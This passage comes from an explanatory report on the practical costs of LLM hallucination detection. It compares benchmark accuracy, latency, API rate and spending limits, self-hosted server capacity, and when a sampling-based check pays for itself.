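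Word overlap ties with the other sampling methods, but this is less surprising than the paper suggests because it uses the same five samples. Mittal and Mittal list this baseline as needing no sampling, yet they define it as a comparison between the base response and those samples. It therefore saves the memory needed for the entailment model but still requires generating every sample. Token margin does avoid sampling, and its confidence intervals overlap with those of every other detector on both models.

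All the runs, including those on TruthfulQA, took about six hours on one Nvidia T4, or roughly 27 seconds per question. The T4 is a data-centre GPU, so a phone would probably take longer.

### Detectors that run without a GPU

If an answer is supposed to follow a source text, a detector running on an ordinary laptop can check it without any samples. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested several such detectors on HaluEval, with 2,000 test examples for each of three tasks. The table shows their AUROC and their speed on an Apple M4 laptop.

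| Detector | Texts per second | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 900 | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Similarity of meaning | 58 | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| BERTScore | 62 | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| Entailment model | 3.9 | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Entailment and similarity together | 3.7 | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

BERTScore matches the words of two texts using a small model's representation of each word in context. The combination in the last row was clearly the best on question answering and dialogue, but every detector performed close to chance on summaries.

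Much of the trouble with summaries arose because the entailment model received only 800 characters of a document that typically had about 3,500. Doubling the limit to 1,600 raised AUROC from 0.567 to 0.629, but doubling it again lowered AUROC to 0.577 because the input then exceeded the model's configured maximum length.

Faujdar and Kadvani got better results by splitting the document into 800-character chunks and comparing each chunk with every sentence of the summary, which raised AUROC to 0.683. Checking a long text takes many queries even without an LLM. This method took about 20 times as many entailment calls, so a single summary would take about five seconds at 3.9 calls a second.

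The results for question answering may not carry over to real chatbots. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers to sound plausible, and they tend to share more words with the source than the true answers do, so Faujdar and Kadvani treat high overlap as a warning sign. In ordinary use, an answer that closely follows its source could well be more reliable, and the overlap scores would then flag the more reliable answers. The entailment model doesn't depend on this pattern, but it accepted the false statement "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama" and flagged very short correct answers, such as "Queen Margrethe II".

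None of these detectors can check an answer that a model gives from memory.

### Response deadlines

*Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the monitoring company Splunk, advises that checks on live answers should finish within 50 to 200 milliseconds. Under the timing assumptions used earlier, a model takes 300 milliseconds to start writing, so even one verification call after the answer would miss that deadline.

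Samples can still meet the deadline if they run in parallel with the base response. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy took only 74 milliseconds to score each answer once the five samples had been generated. But all five must finish on time, and they won't if they run one after another. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* roughly estimates from published settings that five-sample detectors take 20 seconds or more per passage.

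Detectors that read the finished answer once are much easier to fit within a time limit. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests two kinds on an A100 GPU. One labels individual tokens and takes 53 or 81 milliseconds, depending on its size. The other passes the answer through a separate "observer" model and reads that model's internal activations, which takes 60 to 198 milliseconds. Running both at once, each on its own GPU, took 33% longer than the slower one should have taken alone. With the same overhead, the slowest combination would take about 263 milliseconds, which exceeds Splunk's limit.

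The delivery company DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated hallucination check for its support chatbot, but slower responses and heavy token use made it prohibitively expensive. The company switched to a cheap similarity check, backed up by an LLM evaluator.

A two-second limit, which might suit a chatbot better than 200 milliseconds, is long enough for parallel samples and a round of short verdicts, but not for the slower rewording detector. Whatever the limit, the chatbot has to hold back its answer until the check finishes, because if it displays each word immediately, the user may read a mistake before the detector finds it.

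### Request quotas

Drawing ten extra samples to check an answer turns one request into 11. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the lowest standard limit for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. That is enough for 4,000 short answers a minute without checking, but only about 360 with ten extra samples each. The claim-by-claim detector from Farquhar and colleagues needs about 144 calls for a short biography, so it could check only 27 biographies a minute.

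Bursts of requests can cause errors even when the total per minute is well below the limit. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second. Enforced the same way, a limit of 4,000 a minute would allow about 67 a second. If each question takes one request for the answer and ten for the samples, that is enough for six users to ask a question at the same moment.

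For long prompts, caching lowers the bill and also allows more checked answers a minute, because Anthropic doesn't count input tokens read from the cache toward its input limit. If each question came with a different 4,000-token document, that limit would allow about 45 checked answers a minute without caching. Caching would raise this to about 360, where the request limit applies.

Spending caps can be stricter than rate limits. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 on its three standard tiers. A short Sonnet answer with ten samples costs $0.00836, so $500 pays for about 60,000 answers. At 360 answers a minute, that would take less than three hours. Checking a million answers a day would bring the monthly bill to about $251,000, more than the highest cap, compared with about $23,000 for the same answers without the detector. Larger customers can negotiate a higher limit.

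Small projects can make far fewer extra queries. In July 2026, Google limited new paying customers of its Gemini service to $10 of spending in any ten minutes. An app that already spent $1 every ten minutes would exceed that limit if it added ten short samples to each answer. GitHub offers free access for experiments, but its cheapest plans allow only 50 requests a day to its "high" tier of models. That is enough for four answers a day with ten samples each, and the claim-by-claim check of one biography would take three days.

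### Fixed server capacity

An organisation that runs its own model can't simply buy more requests during a busy hour. Suppose answering uses a fraction *u* of the server's capacity, a check takes *r* times as much work as an answer, and the organisation checks a share *f* of the answers. Checking then uses *f* × *u* × *r* of the capacity, and the total can't be more than 1:

*u* + *f* × *u* × *r* ≤ 1

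*f* ≤ (1 − *u*) / (*u* × *r*)

With *u* at 0.5 and *r* at 15, the limit is 0.5 / 7.5, or 6.7%. The table shows the limit for other values.

| Work per check, relative to an answer | Server 25% busy | 50% busy | 80% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.7% | 1.7% |

If checking an answer takes 15 times as much capacity as producing it, an organisation that checks every answer can use at most 1/16 of its capacity for answering. It would need 16 times as much hardware as it needs for the answers alone.

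The ratio *r* measures work on the server, which can differ from the token ratio. For example, ten parallel samples may take less than ten times the work of one answer. Users have to queue when a server runs at 100%, so an organisation may want to keep total use below 80%. In that case, the limit in the first example falls from 6.7% to 4%.

The share of answers a server can check also depends on the time of day. A server that is 50% busy on average might be 90% busy at its peak, when it could check only 0.7% of answers. If the checks can wait until night, the limit depends on the average load and goes back up to 6.7%.

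The same arithmetic applies to an entailment model on a separate machine. At 3.9 texts a second, the laptop in Faujdar and Kadvani's benchmark could make about 337,000 single checks a day. With the method that splits long documents, it could check about 17,000 summaries a day.

### When is a check worth its price?

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, ruled out regenerating answers to monitor its customers' chatbots because the extra calls often raise costs by 5 to 10 times. It uses an LLM to judge answers instead. Such an increase can still be worth paying when the original cost is very small, depending on the losses that the check prevents.

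Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the detector catches, and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. Let *a* be the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, and *F* the cost of each false alarm, such as a few minutes of someone's time. A check pays for itself if:

price per check < *e* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *a* × *F*

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, the detector catches half of them, and each error costs $1. Checking prevents an average loss of $0.025 per answer. If the detector also flags 10% of right answers and each false alarm costs $0.05, false alarms cost $0.00475 per answer. The check therefore saves money only if it costs less than about $0.020 per answer.

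Ten short samples on Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.0076 and would be worth running. On Anthropic's most expensive model, they cost $0.0304 and would not be worth running unless an error cost more than about $1.41. If every response includes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, ten samples on Sonnet 5.5 cost about $0.21, and an error would have to cost about $8.50 to make them worth running.

A more accurate model can make checking less worthwhile. If only 1% of answers are wrong and everything else stays the same, checking prevents a loss of $0.005 per answer, but false alarms cost almost as much. A check is then worth at most about $0.00005.

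This calculation compares checking with doing nothing, which overstates the value of sampling if a cheaper detector is available. Suppose a single-pass detector catches 40% of the errors, with the same false alarms and no extra tokens. Ten samples would raise that to 50%, which is worth 0.05 × 0.10 × $1 = $0.005 per answer. The samples cost $0.0076 per answer, so they are worth running only if the single-pass detector isn't available.

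### Where many queries are affordable

Audits of past answers avoid most of these limits because nobody is waiting for the result. HalluDetect could review old conversations using about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot did. Anthropic's smallest standard batch queue holds 200,000 requests, enough to sample each of 20,000 short answers ten times. Those samples would cost $76 on Sonnet at the half-price batch rate. Long documents fill a queue faster when its limit is set in tokens. Google's lowest paid tier limited some models to 3 million queued tokens, enough for only about 70 answers if each needs ten samples that all include a 4,000-token document.

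A busy service can lower the cost by checking only a sample of its traffic. Fiddler, another monitoring company, says that scoring 10% of traffic cuts the number of LLM verdicts by about 90%, and that scoring 5% to 20% often suffices to follow trends. According to Braintrust's *Sampling rate*, Dropbox also scores only a share of its live queries to keep costs manageable.

The number of checks matters more than the percentage. In the example above, the detector flags half of the 5% of answers that are wrong and a tenth of the other 95%, or 12% in total. An operator who knows those two rates can work backwards from the flags to the error rate:

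error rate = (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 5%

With 10,000 random checks, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, whether the service gives 100,000 answers a day or a million. The samples would cost $38 at Sonnet's batch price. The operator would still need some labelled answers to measure the two rates, and spot checks don't help users whose answers weren't checked.

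Multi-query detectors are also well suited to making training labels, as with semantic entropy probes, because the cost comes only once. The economics were the same when DoorDash began screening chat messages for profanity, threats and sexual content, although this was moderation rather than hallucination detection. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company trained its own model on about 10 million messages from the first phase of the project, which had relied partly on a costlier LLM. The new model responds in under 300 milliseconds and clears most messages. Those it flags go to the LLM, which can take up to three seconds.

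Finally, multi-query detectors are worth running on a small number of answers where mistakes are very expensive. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a system that verifies only the high-stakes parts of retrieved documents. If an error costs $100 instead of $1, the break-even price in the earlier example rises from $0.020 to about $2.50 per check, enough to pay for ten samples with long hidden reasoning.

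Suppose 5,000 of a million daily answers concern drug doses, and each response includes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Sampling those 5,000 answers ten times each would cost about $1,040 on Sonnet, adding 5% to a daily bill of $20,760. The operator can select these answers by subject, so a wrong dose gets checked even when the model is confident in it. If the model would repeat the wrong dose in every sample, some of the money would be better spent on asking a different model or looking the dose up.
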